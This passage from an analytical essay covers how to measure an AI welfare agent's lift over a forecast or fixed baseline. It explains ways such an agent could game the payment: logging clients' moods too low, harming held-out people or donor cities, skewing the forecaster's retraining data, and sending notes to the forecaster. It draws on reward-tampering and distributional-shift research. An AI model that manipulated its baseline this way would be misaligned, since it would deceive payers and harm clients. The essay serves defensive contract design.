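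which is 58 + 2 = 60 in the example above. *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* shows that in large samples, the method is exactly as precise as adjusting for a prognostic score. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for the saving, that a model explaining half the variance roughly halves the sample a study needs. The rule becomes unreliable when fewer than about 20 cases have known outcomes, so a payer shouldn't try to correct 10,000 forecasts with a dozen people.

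The payer should decide in advance to apply the correction, instead of waiting to see whether the forecasts look biased, because a test with 100 people held out would detect a 2-point bias only about 38% of the time. The correction adds a random error of about 1.2 points, or $119,000 per payment, so for a single payment it helps only if the bias is likely to be larger than that. The case for it is stronger over a long contract, because random errors tend to cancel out while bias accumulates.

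None of this reduces leverage, the credit the agent gains when one held-out person loses a point. That person's score still has the same weight in the average, so with 100 people held out and 9,900 served, leverage is still 99. If the payer uses a better forecast to cut the holdout from 360 people to 130, 230 more people get the agent, but leverage rises from 27 to 76.

The correction also restores the agent's incentive to degrade the baseline, because harm to held-out people affects the calculation in the same way as overly high forecasts.

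### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

A payer could ask a general AI forecaster for the baseline instead of training a special model. These forecasters are usually built on large language models that search for news and data, and they have become very good at predicting events whose outcomes people can check. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of them were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. ForecastBench tests predictions of events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from data series such as economic statistics.

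The claim depends on extrapolation, because the institute compared newer AI systems with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human record, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus up to May, found professional forecasters still ahead. It cautions against relying on claims of parity based on events that had already happened, because the answers can leak into the AI's training data or search results. But on September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

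Some of the accuracy on ForecastBench may come from market prices, which a welfare forecaster wouldn't have because no market predicts how a particular client will feel next year. For questions from prediction markets, the test gives entrants a recent market price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with that price in *The Copier Line*. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none, including the superforecasters, did significantly better. ForecastBench also ran its own simpler models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

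Forecasting a baseline also differs from ordinary forecasting because it requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of what happens if some condition holds. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Astral Codex Ten interviewed thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

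Even an accurate conditional forecast may not give the payer the baseline it needs. A forecaster could correctly predict that people who don't use the agent will average 65, perhaps because they have fewer problems to begin with. The payer needs to know how its clients would fare without the agent, which is a causal question. The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what would have happened, but a payer can't rerun a client's year.

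If every client has the agent, nobody can find out which baseline forecasts were right. The payer can score the model's predictions for the months before launch, when nobody had the agent, but a model that did well in those months may fail after a recession or after better free chatbots appear. To check whether the model still works, the payer needs data on people without the agent. It can use an ordinary holdout to score the forecasts against comparison welfare, or pure-control towns to score them against no-agent welfare.

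## Keeping the agent's influence out of the forecast

The agent can hardly influence a forecast if someone else freezes the model and makes every prediction before the agent starts work. But clients lose jobs and fall ill for reasons unrelated to the agent, so a payer with a long contract will want to update the forecasts. Much of the recent information about clients comes from the agent or reflects what it has done, so updating can let the agent's influence into the forecasts. The agent earns more if that influence lowers them.

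### Inputs the agent can change

Suppose a health-coaching agent keeps each client's mood log, and a client's forecast falls by half a point for every point their logged mood falls. If the agent logs everyone's mood 10 points too low, each forecast falls by 5 points. With 10,000 clients at $10 a point, the payer owes an extra $500,000, though nobody's welfare has changed. The agent could also lower the forecasts without lying, by asking about mood mainly on Monday mornings, when clients may feel worse.

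Some of the forecast's inputs change because the agent does its job well. If the forecast gives a weight of 0.7 to a client's latest welfare score, an agent that has raised that score by 3 points also raises the next forecast by 2.1 points. The payer then credits the agent with only 0.9 points.

The problem is easier to see as two causal paths:

agent's action → client's welfare → payoff

agent's action → mood log → forecast → payoff

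Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams like this to identify which things an agent could benefit from influencing. An agent can increase its reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path from its action to the reward. Removing any arrow from the lower path therefore removes the reason to falsify the log. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because the forecaster might receive the mood log and ignore it.

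Farquhar and colleagues cut the path with path-specific objectives, which compute the reward using the value the log would have had under some default behavior. They suggest three ways to set that value. The simplest is to keep using the log from before the agent started, which works if moods change little. A payer that knows how moods usually develop can instead adjust the old log to match, for example by assuming that very low moods partly recover. The most principled way is to simulate the log under a default policy that the payer trusts, but this requires a good model of the client. In every case, the substitute value must not depend on anything the agent has done.

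They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent rewarded as if the person had stayed put takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person falls in by accident. Likewise, a coaching agent could still read the mood log and respond to a bad week, but it would gain nothing by recording a bad week that never happened.

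In general, nobody can measure the effect along a single path by experiment, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A payer mostly avoids this problem because the forecaster is software, and the payer can run it with the old log in place of the new one. But the payer has to cut every path from the agent to the forecast. If a client's doctor writes notes based on what the agent said, the agent can still influence the forecast through those notes even when the mood log is frozen. The payer also has to collect the starting data itself, because an agent that conducts the intake interview can make the client's answers gloomier.

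### What clean inputs cost

The safest approach is to drop every input the agent can influence, but this makes the forecast less accurate. Suppose it lowers the share of variance the forecast explains from 64% to 36%. The leftover standard deviation rises from 12 points to √0.64 × 20 = 16 points. To measure the lift as precisely as before, a payer who corrects the forecast with a small holdout needs (16/12)² = 1.78 times as many people, or 178 instead of 100.

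At a lift of 3 points, withholding the agent from another 78 people forgoes 234 person-points a period, worth $2,340 at the payer's rate. If the agent lowered its clients' forecasts by one point, the payer would overpay by almost $100,000. Clean inputs are therefore well worth the larger holdout, unless very few people will agree to go without the agent. Their drawback is even smaller without a holdout, because random forecast errors largely cancel over 10,000 clients. The typical payment error from them rises only from $12,000 to $16,000.

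Contaminated inputs can still inflate the measured lift when a holdout is used to correct the forecast. The correction works when the forecasts are equally wrong for both groups, but the agent keeps mood logs only for its clients, so it can skew its clients' forecasts alone. Suppose the forecast for both groups is 60, clients score 63, and held-out people score 60. If the agent lowers its clients' forecast to 58, the measured lift rises from 3 points to 5.

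A payer that drops inputs from the forecast can recover some accuracy by using older values of them, such as the welfare score from before the agent started. It can also add recent data that one agent can barely affect, such as the national unemployment rate.

### Retraining on people the agent has affected

Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the information a reward function receives from changing the function itself, which includes interfering with the feedback that trains it. Freezing clients' inputs prevents the agent from changing the information the forecaster receives, but retraining the forecaster on data from after the agent's launch would still let the agent change the forecaster itself.

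The agent's credit depends on whose data the payer uses to retrain the model. If the payer uses clients' data, the forecast for people like them rises to 63, the score they reach with the agent, and the lift disappears. Using data from people without the agent lowers the forecast if the agent has harmed them. For example, if competition for jobs has reduced their scores from 60 to 56, the credit rises from 3 points to 7.

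If the forecasting model is retrained on 1,000 people and the agent is paid for 9,000 clients, the agent's leverage is about 9, the same as with a 10% holdout. With 100,000 people in the training data, its leverage would be only 0.09, but competition for jobs could still lower everyone's score.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates the retraining problem that affects medical risk scores. In its example, about half of people have a bad outcome without the model. Once the model is in use, people flagged as high-risk get help that always works, and bad outcomes fall to about 3%. A new model trained on those results predicts that the high-risk people are safe, so it flags nobody, and bad outcomes return to about half.

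They proved that data from after deployment aren't enough to recover the baseline without further assumptions. The payer needs outcomes without the system, or measurements of whatever it acts through. For a system that advises doctors, a researcher could ask each doctor which treatment they would choose before they see the prediction. Combined with data on how similar patients fare under each treatment, this gives the outcome without the system, provided that the system affects patients only through the treatment. (If something else influences both the treatment and the outcome, the researcher has to measure that too.)

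Boeken and colleagues admit that their requirement can be restrictive. It looks nearly impossible to meet for an agent that affects its clients through hundreds of conversations and errands. A payer would do better to retrain the forecasting model only on people the agent hasn't reached, such as residents of distant towns, and to stop retraining when no such people are left.

### Forecasts that people react to

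A forecast can also change the outcome because somebody reads it and acts on it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property site Zillow, whose predictions of house prices affect what houses sell for. Welfare forecasts could do the same. Suppose a caseworker gives extra help worth 10 points to anyone with a forecast below 50. Without help, Ben would score 45. If the model predicts 45, he gets the help and scores 55. If the model learns from this and predicts 55, he gets no help and scores 45.

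*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it invalidated published economic forecasts. Later scholars replied that some forecast will match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. The caseworker's cutoff breaks that condition. If she instead gave half a point of help for every point by which the forecast fell below 60, a forecast of 50 would get Ben 5 points of help and come true.

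Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied such effects under the name performative prediction. Early work looked for models that stop changing when their owner keeps retraining them on the data they influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that these stable models can perform far worse than the best available model when each is judged on the data it influences. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions influence the data, but also that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

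*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for models that work well on the data they bring about. A payer wants something slightly different, a prediction that the agent will prove wrong, much as Boeken and colleagues want a warning that prevents what it warns of. An accurate forecast of how clients fare with the agent would be 63, and the agent would earn nothing.

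*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. This claim seems too strong for a forecast that nobody sees. A welfare payer can keep its forecasts sealed until it has collected the final scores, which also makes it harder for the agent to learn which log entries lower the forecast.

### When selection rewards changing the data

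An agent might learn to shift the forecaster's training data even if its developer rewards it only for the current quarter. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two small tests in which an algorithm can do better by changing the data it will meet later, though this behavior is unwanted.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The second test is a game in which giving up half a point now adds a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so a learner should never give up the half point.

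Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations often failed. Those that happened to make the sacrifice did better later, so the procedure copied them, although nobody had trained any learner to plan ahead. Q-learning, a common training method, failed the game in three of five runs without this copying.

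A company could do something similar by training several versions of its agent on each quarter's pay and keeping the one that earns the most over a year. If one version happens to lower the welfare of people whose data will retrain the forecaster, later forecasts will be lower and that version will earn more for beating them. The company will then keep it without knowing why it earned more.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior by rotating the learners among parallel copies of the task, so that a different learner benefited from each sacrifice. This nearly eliminated the behavior in both tests, but it didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation, where the articles that readers see change their interests. Farquhar and colleagues later found that rotation slowed the change in readers' interests at first but increased it in the end. Their method reduced the change with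 no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed interests somewhat, because readers in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see.

All of these are toy worlds. They show that selection can bring out an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden, but they don't show how often this would happen with a real welfare agent. A payer doesn't need to know that if it never retrains the forecaster on people the agent can reach.

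### Forecasters that learn from each other

If caseworkers do need to see forecasts, the payer could hide some at random and train the model only on the people whose forecasts were hidden. The counterfactual oracle works this way, learning only from occasions when nobody saw its answer. But this can fail when there are several such models. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes) describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. When OpenAI hides its oracle's answer, people still see the answer from DeepMind's, and vice versa. Each oracle therefore learns to predict a world that is reacting to the other one's answer.

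For example, the fictional company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's test makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a prediction, and otherwise 4.2 plus 60% of the prediction. Suppose oracle B has published a prediction of 6. Whenever oracle A's answer is hidden, people react to B's and the profit is 7.8, so A learns to predict 7.8. B then learns to predict 8.9 in the same way, and their predictions keep rising towards the self-fulfilling answer of 10.5.

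A city and a health insurer that both forecast residents' welfare could have the same problem if caseworkers see both forecasts. They can mostly avoid it by hiding their forecasts for the same people at the same time. In the example, both oracles would then learn only from rounds with a profit of 6. This doesn't help if someone outside the arrangement also publishes forecasts. Rubi and Johannes also warn that people who want a hidden answer will rephrase the question and ask again, so the staff of both organizations would have to leave those cases alone.

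### Models that make the same mistakes

A forecaster with clean inputs and training data may still be too similar to the agent. If both run on the same model, the agent can guess how the forecaster will react to a pessimistic note by considering how it would react itself. It could then work out which notes lower the forecast without ever seeing a forecast.

Choosing a model from another company helps only somewhat, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs drawn from hundreds of models, using questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.9% of the time, although no public information links them. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree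 a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a payer who picks the two best models may get two that make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern about using AI models to judge each other.

Asking more models doesn't solve this either, because they often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single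 model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which mark several good models wrong on questions they answered correctly. Nobody has shown that errors in welfare forecasts are as similar. Suppose each model's forecasts are typically off by 2 points. Averaging five models would reduce the typical error to 0.9 points if their errors were independent, but only to 1.8 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

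The agent could also send the forecaster messages. If the forecaster is a language model that reads clients' notes, the agent could write a note telling it to expect a bad year. If the forecaster searches the web, the agent could publish a page for it to find. The payer can prevent both by giving the forecaster only numbers and ticked boxes, and no internet access.

### Testing for contamination

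Krueger and colleagues' two small tests are the closest to a ready-made check. A payer could ask for a larger version before signing the contract. The company would run its agent among simulated people, once with a frozen forecaster and once with a forecaster that retrains on people without the agent. In both runs it would select versions of the agent by how much they earn, as it does in reality. If people without the agent fare worse when the forecaster retrains, the agent is changing the data the forecaster learns from.

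Once the agent is working, the payer can rerun the original model on each client's data from before the agent started and compare the results with the updated forecasts. Suppose the original forecasts average 60 and the updated ones 57. If a recession caused the difference, updated forecasts for similar people in a city without the agent should have fallen too. If they haven't, the payer should use the original forecasts.

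The payer can measure how much the agent could gain from an input by altering it and seeing how far the forecast moves. For example, it might take several hundred records, lower the mood logs by 10 points and run the model again. If the forecasts drop by 5 points, the agent could gain 5 points by lowering the logs by the same amount. The payer should also worsen several inputs at once, because one bad mood log may have little effect on the forecast unless the notes and sleep records are also bad. If the forecast doesn't move when the payer changes the inputs the agent can influence, the agent can't use them to manipulate it.

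It also helps to compare the forecaster with a different kind of model. Because language models make similar errors, the best choice is probably a plain regression that predicts welfare from age, income and earlier scores, fitted to data from before the launch. It will be less accurate for individuals, but notes and their tone can't affect it. If the regression's average forecast is 60 and the language model's is 57, the payer should find out which inputs account for the difference. Agreement between two language models is much weaker evidence that either is right than agreement between a language model and the regression.

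If the payer forecasts everyone's welfare from the same kinds of data, clients and people in the holdout should have nearly the same average forecast, because chance decided who got the agent. With 1,000 of 10,000 people held out and a forecast that explains 64% of the variance, a gap of more than about 1 point would arise by chance only 5% of the time. A larger gap suggests that the agent has changed the data used in its clients' forecasts.

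The payer can also compare the forecasts for held-out people with their actual scores. If the forecasts average 60 and the scores average 56, a holdout of 1,000 is large enough to rule out chance. The forecaster may be too optimistic, or the agent may have harmed the holdout. To find out which, the payer can make the same comparison in towns where the agent has never operated. If people there also score 4 points below their forecasts, the forecaster is too optimistic. If they score as predicted, the payer should keep the forecast and investigate what happened to the people in the holdout.

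## Fixing the baseline before the agent acts

A forecast is safest when the payer has frozen its inputs and model. The payer can go further and fix the baseline itself before the agent acts, either as a number or as a rule for computing one.

### The envelope

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a reward written in an envelope to show why timing matters. If a designer tells an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can open the envelope to learn that reward but can't change it. If the designer instead tells it to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write an easy one itself. A third option is to tell the agent to maximize the reward that somebody would have written an hour from now if the designer had never switched the agent on. The agent can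 still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the note doesn't change what would have been there without the agent.

Learning about the reward is uninfluenceable in the first and third cases, meaning that the reward depends only on facts the agent may discover but can't change. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that the agent can't change the expected result. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because the reward still favors white half the time, but the agent switches and then loses on purpose, which is much easier than winning. A payer should therefore check that the agent can't change the baseline at all, not just that it can't lower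 the baseline on average.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world, where the agent could collect either money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. Asking a parent settled which career was right. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. Until it asked, its reward was an average of the banker's and the doctor's, so it expected 4.9 points for collecting the money, although the true reward was −0.1. A second agent, whose reward depended on what its mother would say under a default plan, took the stethoscope and earned 0.9. A welfare agent could similarly gain by delaying a survey if the contract used a low provisional baseline until the results came in.

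A baseline can be a fixed number or no-agent welfare, Y0*, which is the welfare the client would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a similar counterfactual. It describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who have one. The robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The problem disappears if the reward depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. This works because the designer knows what an ID check would do, but a payer can only estimate how a client's year would have gone without the agent, for example with a model-made forecast.

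### A number or a rule

A fixed number, such as 60, needs no further data. A fixed rule, such as "60 plus the average change in three named cities without the agent", can adjust for a recession, but it depends on later data. If the agent can make people in those cities worse off, it can lower the baseline and increase its pay, even though the payer wrote the rule in advance.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. A contract that lets the parties adjust the baseline "when circumstances change" has the same weakness, because the company will ask only for adjustments that raise its pay. Before the agent starts, the payer should give an outside party a dated copy of the details below.

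| What to register | Example | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Monthly scores of all 10,000 eligible people over the past year | The company picks the months with the lowest scores |
| Formula | The average of the 12 monthly scores, plus the average change in three named cities | The company tries several formulas and argues for the lowest result |
| Exclusions | Drop a month if fewer than 80% of people answered | The company leaves out good months as "unusual" |
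| Expiry | One year after the start | A baseline that has become too low stays in force |
| Amendments | Only an outside statistician can make them, and only to correct errors | The company bargains over the baseline once it knows what each change is worth |

Leaving even one of these open can greatly inflate the credit a company receives. If monthly averages typically vary by 1 point around 60, the lowest of 12 will be about 58.4. A company that could pick its baseline month would gain 1.6 points of credit, more than half of the true lift in the running example.

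### The gap before the start

Committing to a baseline doesn't protect against manipulation of the data before the commitment. The Maine paper mills knew which five days would set their baselines, and a welfare agent could exploit a similar opportunity if it learned about the contract before the baseline measurement ended.

Suppose the agent is paid during a measurement window of w periods, which sets the baseline for the next K periods. If the agent lowers measured welfare by d points during the window, it loses w × d points of credit per person and gains K × d points afterwards, a return of K/w. If one month sets the baseline for the next 12, the agent gains 12 points for every point it gives up. With 10,000 clients and a monthly rate of $10 a point, lowering everyone's score by 2 points during that month would cost the agent $200,000 and earn it $2.4 million. If the agent isn't paid during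 the window, it gives up nothing by lowering scores.

The company can benefit without sabotaging anything. If it already runs a simpler app for the same people, it can postpone an upgrade until the window closes. A longer window reduces the return, but the agent still profits unless the window contains at least as many paid periods as the baseline will cover.

The baseline should come from data collected before the agent or the company had any information about the scheme. For example, a city could take the scores from last year's routine survey and only then announce the contract. The city should also keep the agent away from clients until the baseline data are in, because an agent trained on many earlier contracts may have learned that the first month usually sets the baseline, even if nobody has told it about this contract.

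The payer should fix the start date too. Many of the forest-conservation projects discussed below said they had started long before the year they were certified, which let them claim credits for past years. A welfare company that could choose its start date in hindsight would choose one just before scores began to rise.

### Drift

The older the baseline data, the more time welfare has to change for reasons unrelated to the agent before the contract ends. Suppose the baseline is fixed at 60, and welfare would rise by 0.25 points a month without the agent, perhaps because rents are falling. After a year, people would average 63 without the agent and 66 with it. The payer would credit the agent with 6 points instead of 3, and would credit an agent that did nothing with 3.

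| Months since the baseline was fixed | Credit if welfare drifts up by 0.25 a month | Credit if it drifts down by 0.25 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 24 | 9 | −3 |

The true lift is 3 points throughout. A payer who expects drift of this size and can accept an error of 1 point should stop using a fixed baseline four months after its data were collected. If the data were already three months old when the agent started, the baseline can be used for only one month of the agent's work.

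Krakovna and colleagues distinguish a starting-state baseline from an inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. A fixed number is a starting-state baseline, and no-agent welfare corresponds to an inaction baseline. In a toy sushi restaurant, two of the three penalties they tried with a starting-state baseline made the agent keep a dish from a customer. None of the penalties with an inaction baseline did this, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway.

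A welfare contract that deducts pay whenever a client falls below their starting score can give an agent the same reason to block change. Suppose a client who scores 60 wants to leave a secure job and retrain, which would lower her score to 52 for a year and raise it later. The agent could avoid the deduction by talking her out of it. If the deduction applied only when she fell below the score she would have had without the agent, the agent would lose no pay over her decision, because she would have dropped to 52 anyway. But paying for lift would still reward the agent for keeping her at 60 that year. To remove that incentive, the payer has to measure her welfare for long enough to include the benefits of retraining.

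A frozen baseline also lets a company claim credit for improvements it didn't cause. The company can offer the agent in cities where a new hospital is about to open or wages are about to rise. It can avoid cities where a factory is closing, because an agent that fully prevents a 3-point fall in welfare earns nothing.

The contract should define inaction as never having deployed the agent. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent did nothing. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such methods, raises the same problem for any task that is harmful to interrupt. If the baseline were the outcome of stopping the agent today, the payer would be paying it for not abandoning clients halfway through a benefits claim.

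### When the baseline follows past results

A payer could deal with drift by resetting the baseline each year to the previous year's results. But an agent that does well this year would then face a higher baseline next year, which gives it a reason to hold back. The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed this problem, the ratchet effect, in 1980. Factory managers have the same incentive when planners raise their target after a good year.

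Suppose welfare without the agent stays at 60, and the agent keeps its clients at 63 for five years. With a fixed baseline, the agent gets credit for 3 points a year, or 15 in total. If the payer resets the baseline each year to the previous year's score, the agent gets 3 points in the first year and nothing afterwards. Each of the first four years' scores is added to the agent's credit in that year and subtracted the next year as the baseline. The five credits therefore add up to the final score minus the first baseline, however well or badly off the clients were in the years between.

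Ruling out negative payments makes this worse. An agent that helped only in the first, third and fifth years would be credited with 9 points, three times as much as one that helped every year. Moving the baseline only a third of the way each year weakens the ratchet but doesn't remove it. The agent that helped every year would then be credited with 3, 2, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 points, or 7.8 in total.

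Less frequent resets also give the agent another measurement window to exploit. If the final year of a five-year contract sets the baseline for the next five years, an agent that lets welfare fall by one point in that year and then restores it loses credit for one point but gains credit for five, one in each year of the new contract.

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has tried to balance drift against the ratchet. It pays groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organizations, a share of what they save compared with a spending benchmark. If the benchmark follows actual spending in the region, an organization's own savings lower it. For agreements starting from 2024, Medicare's main program therefore sets a third of the benchmark's growth in advance for five years and bases the rest on actual spending growth. A welfare payer could divide the adjustment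 in the same way, assuming no drift for a third of it and using outside data for the rest. Drift of 3 points over a year would then cause an error of 1 point.

### Synthetic control

Another way to update the baseline is to use people the agent doesn't serve. Even if no single city resembles the one with the agent, a weighted average of several might. Economists developed this method, called synthetic control, to study the effects of state policies. The comparison cities are called donors.

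1. List cities where the agent doesn't operate and won't during the contract.
2. Collect their past scores and those of the city that will get the agent.
3. Find weights that make the donors' average match the served city's past scores as closely as possible. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to 1.
4. Test the method on earlier data. Fit weights on the first part of the record and check that the average keeps tracking the served city in the rest.
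5. Freeze the weights before the agent starts.
6. Apply them to the donors' later scores. The result is the baseline.

In this example, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| City | Weight | Spring | Summer | Fall | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.5 | 62 | 64 | 64 | 66 |
| Donor B | 0.3 | 52 | 52 | 54 | 58 |
| Donor C | 0.2 | 57 | 57 | 59 | 63 |
| Weighted average | | 58 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
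| Served city | | 58 | 59 | 60 | 66 (with the agent) |

The later baseline is 0.5 × 66 + 0.3 × 58 + 0.2 × 63 = 63, so the agent is credited with 3 points. A baseline frozen in the fall would have credited it with 6. (A real contract would need a much longer record, because three donors could match three seasons by luck.)

The payer can fix the list of donors, the past data, the formula for the weights, the weights themselves and the test in advance. It has to wait only for the donors' later scores. It can't know whether a donor will suffer a flood or start using the agent, so it should also register what it will do in either case. Dropping the donor may not work. Without Donor A, for example, no weights would match the served city, because the other two donors scored lower than the city in every season.

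The payer can estimate the typical error with a placebo test, which applies the same method to each donor as if it had the agent. If donors usually differ from their own synthetic controls by 2 points, a measured lift of 3 points is weak evidence that the agent helped.

Synthetic control also gives the agent a reason to harm the donors. If the payer surveys 1,000 people in Donor A, each point one of them loses lowers the baseline by 0.0005 points, which adds 5 points of credit across 10,000 clients. An agent that works only in another city may be unable to affect these people, but one that competes for remote jobs could.

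### Forest-carbon baselines

Forest-conservation projects show how badly a baseline can go wrong when the people who profit from it also set it. A project earns one carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions it prevents by reducing deforestation. Its baseline is the deforestation its developer expects without the project. Many developers extrapolate the baseline from past deforestation, and it usually stays fixed for 10 years.

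*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 forest conservation projects in six countries with synthetic controls. Of the 26 sites with a good enough match, only six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public information, the projects' own baselines implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, while the synthetic controls supported 5.5 million, or 6.2%. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to offset their emissions.

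West and colleagues suggest three possible reasons the baselines were too high: developers predicted badly, didn't update their baselines, or inflated them to sell more credits. Drift probably explains much of the problem in Brazil, where earlier projects had set their baselines using the high deforestation before a government crackdown began in 2004. But the six countries in this study saw no comparable nationwide fall in deforestation after the projects began, so West and colleagues blame the methods for constructing baselines.

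Those methods gave developers a lot of freedom. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that when nine projects' models were tested against historical deforestation, the highest accuracy was 11.7%, and three models were below 1%. Fixing a baseline in advance stops a developer from changing it later, but not from choosing a bad one. A welfare payer should therefore either choose the baseline itself or have somebody with no stake in the result choose it.

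Verra's *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* objects that the published version of the 2023 study covered only 24 of the 93 projects in Verra's registry. Verra has an interest in defending the projects because it runs the standard that certified them, but the sample wasn't random, so the figures may not apply to all projects.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom belongs to an advisory group at Verra, object more fundamentally in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They say the satellite data miss some deforestation and report some that never happened. If the data detect a share D of real deforestation and wrongly flag a share F of intact forest, and both shares are the same in the project and its controls, the measured difference is only (D − F) times the true difference. In wet tropical forests D is 0.83 and F is 0.002, so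 the measured benefit is 17% too low. In drier parts of Africa D is 0.19 and F is 0.08, so it is 89% too low. An insensitive welfare questionnaire would shrink the measured improvement in the same way.

Mitchard and colleagues also criticize the matching. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest, but three of its four donor areas are mostly savanna. The project was meant to stop logging on land that was entirely within a logging concession, but none of the donor land was in one. When they removed one filter for choosing donors, the results for seven sites reversed. One site in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

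West and colleagues tested how closely their controls matched the projects in the period before the projects began, and accepted a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area. That limit is generous for places that had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in total. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. A welfare payer could make the same mistake by calling a 1-point gap small on a 100-point scale when it is a third of the lift.

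Finally, Mitchard and colleagues found two calculation errors. Correcting them raises the share of justified credits from the published 6.1% to 9.8%, which still leaves about nine in ten credits unsupported. The problems with the satellite data and matching could matter more, because they make the estimates unreliable.

Later studies support the finding that projects claimed far too many credits. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 13.2% of the credits reflected forest that the projects had preserved, according to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*. A synthesis of six independent evaluations covering 44 projects found that four in five had protected forest, but the projects had issued almost 11 times too many credits, according to the University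 of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. Nine projects accounted for much of the excess. The preprint, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2025), adds that the discrepancy doesn't depend on which forest-cover map researchers use, which weakens the objection about satellite data. It links the excess to the developers' choice of control areas and models.

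Good projects can therefore earn far too much if their baselines are wrong. The dispute also shows that synthetic control leaves open many choices that can decide whether a project appears to work. A welfare payer should register the tests for the match along with the formula, and say what happens if the match fails them, such as going back to an ordinary holdout.

### Joining only when the target is favorable

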